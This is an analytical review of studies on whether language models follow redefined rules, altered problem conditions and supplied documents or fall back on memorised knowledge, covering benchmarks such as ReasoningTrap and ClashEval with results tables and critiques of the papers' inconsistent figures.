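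Smaller models still struggle with some base-7 arithmetic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested eight openly available reasoning models on arithmetic in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of one to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved all the base-10 additions at least once. On average, a model failed all 32 attempts on 40% of the base-7 multiplications. These results don't isolate the effect of the base, because multiplying ten-digit numbers is much harder than adding them, whatever the base.

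Liu and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 8% of three-digit base-7 additions at the first attempt, but solved 98% of them at least once in 32 attempts. The model could therefore do nearly all of these sums, but usually got them wrong on a single try. The study did not sort the wrong answers, so some may have come from adding in base 10 and others from arithmetic slips.

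Long reasoning lets a model check its work on such tasks. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), which reuses the 2023 addition prompt on small reasoning models, shows working for 66 + 50 in base 7. The working reaches 146, rather than the ordinary sum of 116. It also converts both numbers to base 10, adds 48 and 35 to get 83, and converts that back to 146.

The 2023 scores are therefore a poor guide to current leading models. More recent tests of leading models change rules less familiar than a number base.

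### Redefined logical operators

*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tests Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 30 short questions about digital logic, written for the study. Some redefine an operator or a circuit component. Others leave out necessary information or contain a contradiction, and on these a model is marked correct only if it points out the problem.

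In this kind of algebra every variable is 0 or 1. AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One question defines AB as A + B and asks the model to simplify AB + A′B. The definition and the usual reading give different results:

- with the supplied definition, (A + B) + (A′ + B) = 1, because either A or A′ is always 1
- with the usual meaning, AB + A′B = (A + A′)B = B

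Claude applied the definition, while GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini answered B, which is the answer under the usual reading. Both of these late-2025 models therefore clearly overrode the definition in a two-line problem.

Across all the redefinition questions, Claude and GPT-5.2 Pro each scored 85.7%, consistent with six correct answers out of seven, and Gemini scored 71.4%, consistent with five. Each model answered each question once. Even if the seven questions were a random sample of such questions, a score of six out of seven would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%. The test shows that these models sometimes override a plain definition, but it is too small to estimate how often.

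Claude's recorded failure on a redefinition is also debatable. The question describes a NAND gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A real NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Claude rejected the description and used the standard behaviour. This is an error if the description is meant as a new definition, but a sensible correction if it is meant as a claim about real NAND gates. Thota and colleagues hedge too, writing that Claude fails "if" the scoring requires the definition in the prompt.

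The paper's totals are inconsistent. The percentages for types of error should add up to 100 for each model, but they add up to 33 for Claude, 67 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 100 for Gemini. Overall accuracy of 90% implies three errors each for Claude and GPT-5.2 Pro, but their scores on separate groups of questions imply two. The list of failures marks eight of Gemini's answers as wrong, but its overall score of 80% implies only six. The paper also states that redefinitions were the hardest group for all three models, but its figures show that GPT-5.2 Pro did slightly worse on questions about ambiguous hardware terms, and that for the other two models redefinitions tied for last place with questions that lack information.

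The individual answers, which concern definitions, are more useful than the totals. None of the redefinition failures the paper describes involves a constant, a price or a measurement.

### Altered problems and distrusted conditions

A reasoning model's long working gives it more chances to apply an unusual condition, but also more chances to reject it. To see which happens, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built ReasoningTrap, a test of 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. Thirty-four of the mathematics problems come from the AIME, an American contest for strong school students, and 50 come from MATH500, a common test set of competition problems.

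A language model proposed five unusual variants of each original mathematics problem. A second model and then a person removed variants that were contradictory, unsolvable or had the same answer as the original. Only 34 of 450 AIME variants and 50 of 650 MATH500 variants remained. The puzzles were adapted from ten well-known ones so that the answer becomes simple.

One contest problem involves a complex number z of modulus 4. In the altered version, z is a positive real number, but reasoning models still treated it as a complex number of modulus 4. Another puzzle starts with a pair of rabbits that are "permanently infertile", so their number never grows. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and produced the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the classic version.

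Jang and colleagues describe a pattern in such working that they call "input distrust", in which the model treats a stated condition as a typing or translation mistake. In one case the prompt said "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", but the model took this for a mistake and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Such distrust would be useful if a document contained a misprinted dose, but the conditions in ReasoningTrap are meant to be taken as given, so it leads to a wrong answer. Jang and colleagues accept that suspecting a user's error is not wrong in itself. Some of the puzzles, such as one about rabbits that never breed, are odd enough that an error seems plausible.

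#### A score for answers that registered the condition

The main score works like a comprehension check applied after the event. A language model reads the first 15 paragraphs of each answer's working and judges whether they take the condition into account. The score, called p-pass@1, is then

p-pass@1 = correct answers that registered the condition / all answers that registered the condition

Suppose a model answers a problem 16 times, notices the condition in 12 answers and gets six of those 12 right. Its p-pass@1 is 50%, because the metric excludes the other four answers.

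The table gives this score without and with long reasoning. The last column gives accuracy on the puzzles, counting every answer. Where only one model is named, it ran with its reasoning mode both off and on.

| Model | AIME variants | MATH500 variants | Puzzles | Puzzles, plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 59.1 → 49.2 | 56.0 → 47.6 | 40.9 → 39.1 | 30.2 → 38.4 |
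| Qwen3-32B | 45.1 → 33.3 | 50.5 → 34.6 | 74.3 → 38.3 | 67.7 → 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2 → 24.1 | 55.5 → 27.5 | 74.2 → 38.5 | 64.5 → 38.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 54.7 → 49.1 | 60.7 → 48.6 | 66.2 → 51.7 | 54.0 → 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6 → 50.5 | 56.6 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 69.4 | 65.9 → 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.8 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 40.4 | 80.0 → 65.9 | 73.3 → 52.8 |

Long reasoning lowers p-pass@1 in every row, but many of the gaps are small. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 49.2% on the AIME variants, against 59.1% for the company's ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. With only 34 problems and stated margins of about seven and eight points, chance could account for this ten-point gap.

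The score may also favour models that reason briefly. Fifteen paragraphs will often cover a whole short solution, so if that solution ignores the condition, the judge finds no trace of it and the wrong answer is left out of the score. A long chain of working is likely to restate the problem near the start, so its answer is counted even if the model later abandons the condition. The puzzle results for the first pair fit this explanation. The judge found that QwQ-32B registered the condition in 98% of its answers and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 73%. QwQ-32B got more of the puzzles right, 38% against 30%, but its p-pass@1 is slightly lower.

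The results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models don't depend on the choice of score. With reasoning switched on, the larger model's plain accuracy fell from 65% to 38% on the puzzles and from 54% to 23% on the MATH500 variants. Drops that large are very unlikely to be due to chance, and both modes use the same underlying model.

### Whether long reasoning helps or hurts

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning after a set number of tokens (words or fragments of words) and made it answer at once. The table gives its p-pass@1 on the altered AIME problems and on the originals.

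| Limit on reasoning | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 53.7 | 31.1 |
| 6,000 tokens | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| 10,000 tokens | 39.8 | 57.6 |
| No added limit | 33.3 | 75.4 |

More reasoning steadily improved the scores on the original problems and lowered them on the altered ones. The altered problems may be easier, which would explain why a short reasoning limit didn't lower the scores on them, but not why the scores rose by 20 points. Qwen3-32B seems to have reached the right answer to those problems early and then abandoned it as it kept reasoning. The MATH500 problems showed the same pattern, with smaller changes.

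An analysis of the models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Jang and colleagues used a text-similarity program to compare each paragraph with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In reasoning models' wrong answers, the paragraphs became more similar to the original solution as the reasoning went on. Accuracy held steady until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped sharply. The measure is rough because solutions to related problems share much of their wording. The study doesn't report how many wrong answers matched the original problem's answer, so it gives no override rate.

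Telling the model to follow the problem as written helped somewhat. The researchers tried three hints, based on the patterns they had seen, which told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions. All three raised its score on the altered problems, the best one from 33% to 45% on the AIME variants and from 35% to 47% on the MATH500 variants. Scores on the original problems barely changed. The problem persisted, as the paper stresses, but a 12-point gain is worth the small effort of adding a sentence to the prompt.

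Long reasoning clearly hurt the Qwen3 models, but not all reasoning models of the time. It made almost no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on either set of mathematics problems, and that model's reasoning mode also made little difference in the study of redefined constants. On the puzzles, however, it lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plain accuracy by 20 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's did not fall. How a company trains its model to reason may matter more than the length of the reasoning, though the study doesn't test this.

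These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The newer reasoning models GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro still missed the redefined AB, so reasoning had not removed the problem by the end of 2025. That test didn't compare them with reasoning switched off, so it can't show whether their reasoning reduced the number of overrides.

ReasoningTrap is indirect evidence about numbers, because its altered conditions mostly change the kind of problem the model has to solve. A user who supplies a new tax rate changes one figure but not the method, so the change looks less like a mistake.

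### Invented physical laws

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tests more recent models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts never state the changed law. Each model reads ten to twelve everyday observations from an imaginary world, works out rules that explain them, rewrites the rules in usable form and uses them to make predictions. Each step runs in a fresh session that receives only the text from earlier steps.

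In the simplest world, force is proportional to speed (F = mv) instead of acceleration (F = ma). A falling object moves at a constant speed, so it falls twice as far in twice the time. Under ordinary gravity it would fall four times as far. A second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops when it is no longer pushed. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second.

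Each model made five attempts at each world. Of the 15 attempts per world, six passed in the F = mv world, six in Aristotle's and none in Decay World. The pass marks are strict, and some failures had nothing to do with memorised physics. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions all five times, but failed three times because its list of rules was badly organised. Without that requirement, the F = mv world would have had nine passes. The test also bans a list of modern terms, and in Aristotle's world one of Claude's attempts lost marks partly for using the word "denser".

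Other failures clearly come from memorised physics. In four of its five attempts at the F = mv world, Gemini answered F = ma, even though the observations it was given contradicted that law.

The predictions are the most direct evidence about numbers. The models sometimes got the direction of a change right but calculated its size from ordinary physics. They did this in 23 of 60 predictions in Decay World and in none of the 45 numerical predictions in the F = mv world. The other 37 Decay World predictions were correct.

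The errors usually came from applying the stated decay to the energy instead of the swing. Suppose a weight on a spring swings 10 cm to each side, and the swing shrinks by 1% a second. After 100 seconds it will measure 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 cm. A model that shrinks the energy by 1% a second instead, then calculates the swing from the energy with the standard formula, gets about 6 cm. The swing still shrinks in this answer, so a reader would have to repeat the calculation to notice the error.

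Some of the 23 errors may come from correctly applying a wrong rule. The model found the right rules for Decay World and restated them correctly in only three of the 15 attempts. All three still failed at least one prediction, but three attempts are too few to estimate how often a model with the right rules will make a wrong prediction. Following a rule stated in the prompt is also easier than having to find the rule first.

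Zhang had each model review its own earlier steps, but this did little good. In every world, the models reported no error in at least two-thirds of their reviews of attempts that contained one.

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested hypothetical reasoning more broadly by asking six leading models 220 open, non-numerical questions, such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100. One of the faults they identify is "premise drift", where an answer slides back towards the real world. But models also lose points for gaps in the explanation and missing mechanisms, so the overall score doesn't measure override on its own.

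### Later sentences that undo a redefinition

A model that accepts a redefinition may not keep to it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested what happens when another sentence follows the instruction. They used 30 ordinary words, which make 870 ordered pairs, and one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

A typical prompt contains an instruction to interpret the word "letter" as if it were "mouse", followed by a sentence to complete, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". The redefinition worked when used by itself. Averaged over all the pairs, the instruction raised the model's probability for the redefined word (here "letter") from about 0% to 59%, and lowered it for the word being replaced (here "mouse") from 18% to 2%.

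The researchers then put one sentence between the instruction and the question. Its effect depended on how it used the two words:

- A sentence that used "letter" where "mouse" belongs, in line with the instruction, changed almost nothing.
- A sentence that used "mouse" in its ordinary sense, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", made "mouse" the likelier completion again.
- A sentence that implied the opposite swap, with "mouse" where "letter" belongs, also reversed the preference.
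- A sentence that used "letter" in its ordinary sense weakened the redefinition without reversing it.

The same sentences had little effect when no redefinition came first. They mattered only as evidence about how to read the instruction.

Returning to "mouse" is also defensible, however. An instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" doesn't forbid using "mouse" for the animal, and an ordinary sentence about a mouse reasonably suggests that the word is still in use.

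The experiment concerns the meanings of words and includes no numbers. A numerical version might redefine a minute as 100 seconds and mention in passing that a film lasts 90 minutes, or an hour and a half. Real prompts often include such remarks, especially when a user pastes in a long document that uses the usual units. If numbers behave as words did here, such a remark could weaken a definition the model would otherwise have followed, and repeating the definition next to the question would be an easy precaution.

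## Experiments that alter a fact in a supplied document

Unlike a redefinition, a figure in a document may be wrong. The best-known test of how models handle correct and false documents is *ClashEval* (Wu et al., 2024). It imitates retrieval-augmented generation, a common method in which software searches for documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt.

### How ClashEval alters its documents

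ClashEval has 1,294 questions in six domains, though the paper's counts for each domain add up to 1,278. The researchers took drug doses from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians; news stories from the Associated Press; and dates, names, places and Olympic records from Wikipedia. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote the questions from these pages.

Each model answered the questions without a document, with the true document and with altered versions of it. For doses, records and news, the researchers multiplied the correct number by ten factors ranging from 0.1 to 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. They altered names and places at three levels, so Miami might become Fort Lauderdale (slight), an invented city called Marisole (significant) or "Miameme" (comical).

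One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, and GPT-4o's closed-book answer was 20 mg. Its answers with a document depended on the figure there:

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (true) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o adopted the document's figure when it was correct and when it was 45 mg, which is 50% too high. Otherwise it kept its own answer of 20 mg. Closeness to its own answer can't explain this, because it rejected 12 mg, which is nearer to 20 mg than 45 mg is. Perhaps it rejected 12 mg because the training text mentions 20 mg doses, which would exceed a maximum of 12 mg but not one of 45 mg.

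Some replies match neither the document nor the model's memorised answer. Asked when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee of the US House of Representatives, GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory (the right year is 1976). When the document gave 1987, the model answered 1977.

### How often each error occurred

The main results cover only cases in which exactly one source, the document or the model's closed-book answer, was right. Of the five olanzapine prompts, only the one with the true figure counts, because both sources were wrong in the other four. The table gives the percentage of replies of each kind.

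| Model | Only document right: kept own answer | Only document right: used document | Only document right: neither | Only memory right: kept own answer | Only memory right: used document | Only memory right: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2 | 90.1 | 5.7 | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1 | 88.1 | 6.8 | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.4 | 86.0 | 6.6 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 |
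| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 90.3 | 5.6 | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7 | 84.1 | 10.2 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3 | 4.1 | 79.3 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 |

When only the document was right, GPT-4o kept its own wrong answer in 4.1% of cases. When only its memorised answer was right, it took the document's wrong answer in 60.8% of cases. The figures for Claude Opus were 4.2% and 31.3%. All six models rarely ignored a correct document, but some accepted a false one twice as often as others did.

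When models failed to use a correct document, memory was usually not the main cause. Every model except Gemini repeated its closed-book answer less often than it gave some other wrong answer. Llama 3, for example, repeated its closed-book answer in 4.1% of cases and gave some other wrong answer in 16.6%.

The wording of the prompt probably raised the number of false values that models accepted. ClashEval's standard prompt instructs the model to use the retrieved text to answer the question, so a model that repeats a wrong dose is also following instructions. Wu and colleagues tried a looser prompt on GPT-4, which told it to consider the text but use reasonable judgement. GPT-4 then followed the documents less, and its choice depended more on its confidence in its own answer.

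Some of ClashEval's reference answers are also doubtful. One of the paper's examples gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require a speed of over 700 km/h. If a reference answer is wrong, the scoring may credit the wrong source. The paper doesn't estimate how many such mistakes remain.

#### Two sets of figures for the same errors

The error rates in the paper's text are half those in its table for all six models, apart from rounding. For Claude Opus, the text gives a prior bias (ignoring a correct document) of 2.1% and a context bias (accepting a wrong one) of 15.7%, while the table gives 4.2% and 31.3%.

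The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the lower figures seem to divide each error by all the cases, including those in which it could not occur. For example, suppose a test has 100 cases in which only the document is right and 100 in which only the memory is right. If Claude Opus ignores the document in 4.2% of the first group, that is 2.1% of all 200 cases. The reported accuracy fits this explanation, since Claude Opus's 74.3% is the average of its 90.1% and 58.5%. The version that Wu and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, contains the same mismatch.

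The table's figures are the better measure because they show how often a model errs when the error is possible. They are slightly lower than they would be under the paper's formal definitions, which also count wrong replies that match neither source. GPT-4o would then have a prior bias of 9.7% and a context bias of 67.3%.

### The size of the change and the model's confidence

In every domain, models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from the true one, but some models adopted altered values more often than others at every distance. The paper reports that Claude Opus accepted wrong information 30% less than GPT-4o for changes of the same size. This presumably means 30 percentage points, since the overall rates were 31.3% for Claude Opus and 60.8% for GPT-4o.

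Models are therefore more likely to repeat a misprint that changes 30 mg to 45 mg than one that changes it to 300 mg, and the smaller error is harder for a human reader to notice. The overall rates also depend on the mix of changes, so GPT-4o's context bias would probably have been above 60.8% if ClashEval had included only small misprints. The same tendency could lead a model to reject a correct figure that has changed greatly since the model was trained, such as a price that has risen tenfold.

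Models also adopted the document's value less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability a model assigned to the tokens of that answer, which they could do for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. A 10-point rise in confidence went with a 4.5-point fall in adoption where the relationship was steepest, and a fall of about one point where it was weakest.

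The paper uses this link in a simple correction. A model answers with and without the document, and a program converts the two confidences to percentile ranks and keeps the answer with the higher rank. The paper reports the results on its halved scale, which makes the correction's drawback look small. When the figures are doubled, GPT-4o accepts wrong documents in 21% of cases instead of 61%, but ignores correct ones in 17% instead of 4%. Llama 3 ignores correct documents in 38% of cases instead of 4%.

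When exactly one source is right, the correction stops GPT-4o from accepting about 39 of every 100 wrong documents, but makes it ignore about 13 more of every 100 correct ones. It therefore does more good than harm only if over a quarter of the documents are wrong. Later work has tested other methods on ClashEval, including debates in *When to Trust Context* (2025). *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that the ranking of methods also depends on how many documents are wrong.

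#### Several documents at once

Retrieval systems often supply more than one document. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each prompt, GPT-4o accepted the altered value in 38% of the cases where only its memory was right, down from 58% with one document. It still used the correct document 87% of the time, down from 90%. The paper's main results give 60.8%, not 58%, for what seems to be the same one-document test.

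The extra documents helped Claude Opus less and harmed it more. It accepted wrong values 24% of the time, down only from 29%, and used correct documents 78% of the time, down from 90%. The latter drop occurred mainly because more replies matched neither source. The added documents may have made the relevant figure harder to find. Some may also have repeated the true value, which would help explain why GPT-4o accepted fewer false ones.

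### One-sentence contradictions in 31 models

ClashEval covers six models from 2024. In 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 openly available models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families to check and extend a 2023 study by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick. None of their prompts concerns a number. Most of them, 47,299 prompts covering 218 countries, state a false capital in one sentence and then ask for the capital, as in the example about Poland and London. Another 1,900 or so concern athletes' sports, book authors, official languages, and companies' founders and headquarters.

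#### Model size

Larger models gave memorised answers more often. Across all 31 models and six kinds of fact, the correlation between size and the rate of memorised answers was 0.53.

This correlation arises partly because larger models know more, which also complicated the study of redefined constants. When given no false statement, the smallest Pythia model answered 13% of the questions correctly and the largest 53%. The correlation was strongest (0.77 to 0.81) for sports, authors, founders and headquarters. It was weaker for capitals (0.48) and official languages (0.43), which nearly all models with at least 1.4 billion parameters know well. Those two kinds of fact therefore better show how size affects whether a model follows the prompt or its memory.

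The rate doesn't rise steadily with model size within families either. Averaged over all countries, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters gave the memorised capital in 64% of cases, but the one with 12 billion did so in 44%. Among the Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions, the rates were 29% with 8 billion parameters, 1% with 14 billion and 12% with 32 billion.

Fouilhé and colleagues also tested whether memorised answers were more frequent for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. They clearly were in 17 of the models, which resembles the ClashEval result that confident answers were harder to displace. The link disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models.

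#### Post-training

After a model's initial training, developers usually post-train it to follow instructions or to reason at length. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, post-training lowered the rate of memorised answers by 13 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5 points in Ministral-3 Reasoning, but raised it by 21 points in Ministral-3 Instruct.

Some individual changes were larger than the averages. On book authors, post-training lowered the rate by 60 points in the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and raised it by 62 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size. All models were given plain text to continue and were stopped after ten tokens. Post-trained models normally receive chat messages, and reasoning models normally write out their reasoning at length, so these rates may not match how they behave in products.

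#### Wording and surrounding text

The wording at the end of the prompt had a much larger effect. After the same false sentence, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt ended in an ordinary question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name.

This 95-point swing is the largest in the paper, although the abstract says wording can change the rate by up to 80 points. The 80-point figure matches a separate analysis of the Pythia models alone, so the researchers may have added the wider comparison without updating the abstract.

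The words "of course" usually introduce common knowledge, so the real capital is a reasonable continuation of the text. None of the prompts specified which source to use. Much of the effect of wording may therefore come from models interpreting an ambiguous prompt in different ways, and a clear instruction would probably reduce that effect.

Fouilhé and colleagues also replaced the single sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim. All 31 models followed the claim more often, with a median gain of 19 percentage points. Qwen3-Base-8B went from 39% to 97%, and 27 of the models followed the passage at least 90% of the time. Model size made little difference with the longer passage, as the smallest Qwen3 model followed it 97% of the time and the largest 94%.

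Stating the false capital twice also led every Pythia model to answer with it in at least 85% of cases. Unrelated text had less predictable effects. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one Pythia model's adoption of the false capital from 29% to 93%, but lowered one Ministral-3 model's by 39 percentage points.

#### What carries over to numbers

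The sensitivity to wording is the result most likely to apply to numbers, since "of course" could introduce a tax rate as easily as a capital city. So how often a model follows the document with one form of question is weak evidence of how often it will with another. The benefit of a coherent passage probably applies to numbers too, because it is consistent with ClashEval, where models read the figure in a full document and used it about 90% of the time when it was right and their own answer had been wrong.

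The exact rates for capitals don't carry over to numbers. A wrong number can be off by 2% or 1,000%, and ClashEval shows that the size of the error affects how often models override it. A wrong capital has no comparable measure of error. Many models have also memorised capitals far better than drug doses or sales figures, so the memorised answer competes more strongly with the prompt.

### Tasks that need only reading

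In the tests described so far, a model might have used its memory because the question seemed to call for it. Sun and colleagues tested this by changing the task while keeping the facts the same. They chose questions with two defensible answers in real sources and identified the one each model had memorised. As a plausible contradiction, they used a passage supporting the other answer. To create an implausible one, they had a language model rewrite the passage to make an absurd claim, such as that a dance party had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

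The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-14B, one of the six models tested. The copying score measures overlap with the correct sentence, while the other rows give accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Task | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Answer only from the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
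| Answer only from memory | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

Contradictions did not hurt the model's performance when it only had to copy a sentence, but they hurt it considerably when it had to interpret the passage and even more when it had to ignore the passage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from late 2025, also had trouble ignoring passages. When told to answer only from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. In ClashEval, too, believable false claims did more damage than absurd ones.

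These are accuracy scores, so they don't show how many wrong answers came from memory. The options also included the memorised answer, which can raise the number of overrides. An explanation of why the passage's answer was right made Qwen2.5-14B rely on the passage more. When the passage plausibly contradicted the model's memory, adding the explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 86% if the model had to use the passage, and lowered it from 26% to 4% if it had to use its memory.

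Sun and colleagues report that every model did worse at answering from the passage alone when the passage contradicted the model's memorised knowledge, but their evidence for this is less consistent than they suggest. In their main results, a plausible contradiction lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on this task from 65% to 29%. In a separate test of differently worded instructions, the same model was given a neutral wording and scored 45% when the passage agreed with its memorised knowledge and 58% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. They state that the pattern stayed the same. Contradictions did lower accuracy on questions to be answered from memory alone in both sets of results.

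### Three situations, tested on newer models

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that earlier studies disagreed because they tested different situations. The document's quality should matter most when a model sees only a contradicting document, and the model's certainty should matter most when it has already stated its own answer. When the prompt says which source to use, that instruction should largely determine which one the model follows.

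The experiments used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put one false sentence before each. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, as a percentage. The two columns with instructions use only 100 of the questions and appear to leave out replies that matched neither source.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
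|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 100 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 100 | 71 |

Instructions had by far the largest effect on the three closed models, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini. With the same false sentence in the prompt, each gave the false answer every time when told to use the document and at most 12% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. Llama and DeepSeek followed the first instruction just as well but often failed to follow the second. When told to ignore the document, GPT-5.5 did so far more reliably than GPT-5.2 did in the study by Sun and colleagues, but that study used a realistic passage instead of one unsupported sentence.

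Despite the high rates for a false sentence, these models may not have abandoned a correct memory each time. Their closed-book accuracy was only 40% to 62%, so they often had no correct answer to abandon. They may also have treated the sentence as a premise because they had no instruction or sign that it might be unreliable.

#### Well-known facts and the language of the prompt

Once a model had committed to an answer, it switched to the false one less often when the subject was well known, which Jeripity Venkata measured by Wikipedia page views. GPT-5.5 switched in 95% of cases for the least-viewed third of subjects and 71% for the most-viewed third. Claude switched in 95% and 72%. The paper's discussion of safety gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its table gives that figure for the least-known ones.

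The three situations are less distinct than the framework suggests. Llama was already less likely to follow the lone sentence on well-known subjects, although certainty wasn't supposed to matter much in that situation. Gemini's behaviour barely changed after it had given its own answer. The experiments didn't vary the quality of the document, so the evidence that quality matters comes from other studies, including the one by Fouilhé and colleagues, which used longer passages.

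A model may also know a fact better in one language than in another. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) gave 14 open models false statements about famous people in 13 languages and told the models to answer from those statements. The models ignored the statements more often in English, French, Swahili and Turkish, languages in which they also recalled facts relatively well.

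In one English prompt, for example, Meta's Llama-3-70B was told that George Washington lives in India and asked where he lives. It apologised, called the statement incorrect and answered that he lived in the United States. The four languages all use the Latin alphabet, so Aggarwal and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of script. If numbers behave the same way, a model might follow a corrected figure in a Nepali document more readily than the same figure in English.

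### Why overrides look rarer here than after redefinitions

After some redefinitions, anchoring rates on the hard questions reached 93%. In ClashEval, GPT-4o and Claude Opus ignored a correct document only about 4% of the time. Much of this gap arises because the two kinds of test count different cases.

ClashEval can count a model as ignoring a correct document only if the model answered wrongly without the document. These are mostly facts the model knows poorly, so it has little reason to reject the document's figure. Redefinition tests use facts that every capable model knows very well, such as the length of a minute. Models tend to keep answers they are confident in, so ClashEval's rate of about 4% may not apply when a correct figure contradicts something the model is sure of.

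In ClashEval, models often override the document when it is wrong. GPT-4o kept its own correct answer in 33% of those cases and Claude Opus in 59%. ClashEval rightly scores these overrides as successes, but they would be failures if the prompt had redefined the figure. Many of the altered figures were far from the true values, which made models less likely to adopt them.

The tasks also differ. To answer ClashEval's questions, the model only has to find a fact stated in the document, whereas the harder redefinition questions require it to use the new value in a longer calculation. Sun and colleagues' results support this explanation, since contradictions did almost no harm to copying but often harmed tasks that required more than copying.

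Some redefinition tests further raised the rate at which models gave the memorised answer, either by listing it as an option or by asking questions for which it is defensible. ClashEval used free-form answers, and its standard prompt told models to use the document.

These differences leave an important case untested. Suppose a tax rate rises from 20% to 22% after a model's training, and a user supplies the new rate and asks for the total of a long invoice. The document is right, but the model may be confident of the old rate, and it has to use the new one in a calculation. ClashEval has no such questions because it was limited to facts that a model could look up without several steps of reasoning.

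## Evidence from training data and from inside the models

In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred which number a model used from its answer. To find out why models sometimes use a memorised value instead of the one in the prompt, researchers have counted how often facts occur in training text and altered parts of a model's network to see whether its answer changes. Their results suggest that memory does compete with the prompt. But studies of units and number comparison have found errors that look like overrides but have other causes.

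### How often a number occurs in training

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, tested three small models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI trained them on the Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers could count how often each number and unit of time appears in it. They then subtracted each model's accuracy on the least common 10% of terms from its accuracy on the most common 10%.

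When GPT-J-6B, the largest of the three models, multiplied numbers below 100 with two solved examples in the prompt, it was 69 percentage points more accurate for the most common numbers than for the least common. In one example, it correctly gave 432 for 24 × 18 but gave 462 instead of 414 for 23 × 18. The number 24 is more common in the Pile than 23.

Unit conversion showed similar gaps. The table gives GPT-J-6B's results with 16 solved examples. Frequency means how often the number and the unit occur close together.

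| Conversion | Accuracy | Gap between common and rare |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to seconds | 58% | 88 points |
| Hours to minutes | 43% | 79 points |
| Years to months | 57% | 59 points |
| Weeks to days | 28% | 31 points |
| Decades to years | 100% | 0 points |

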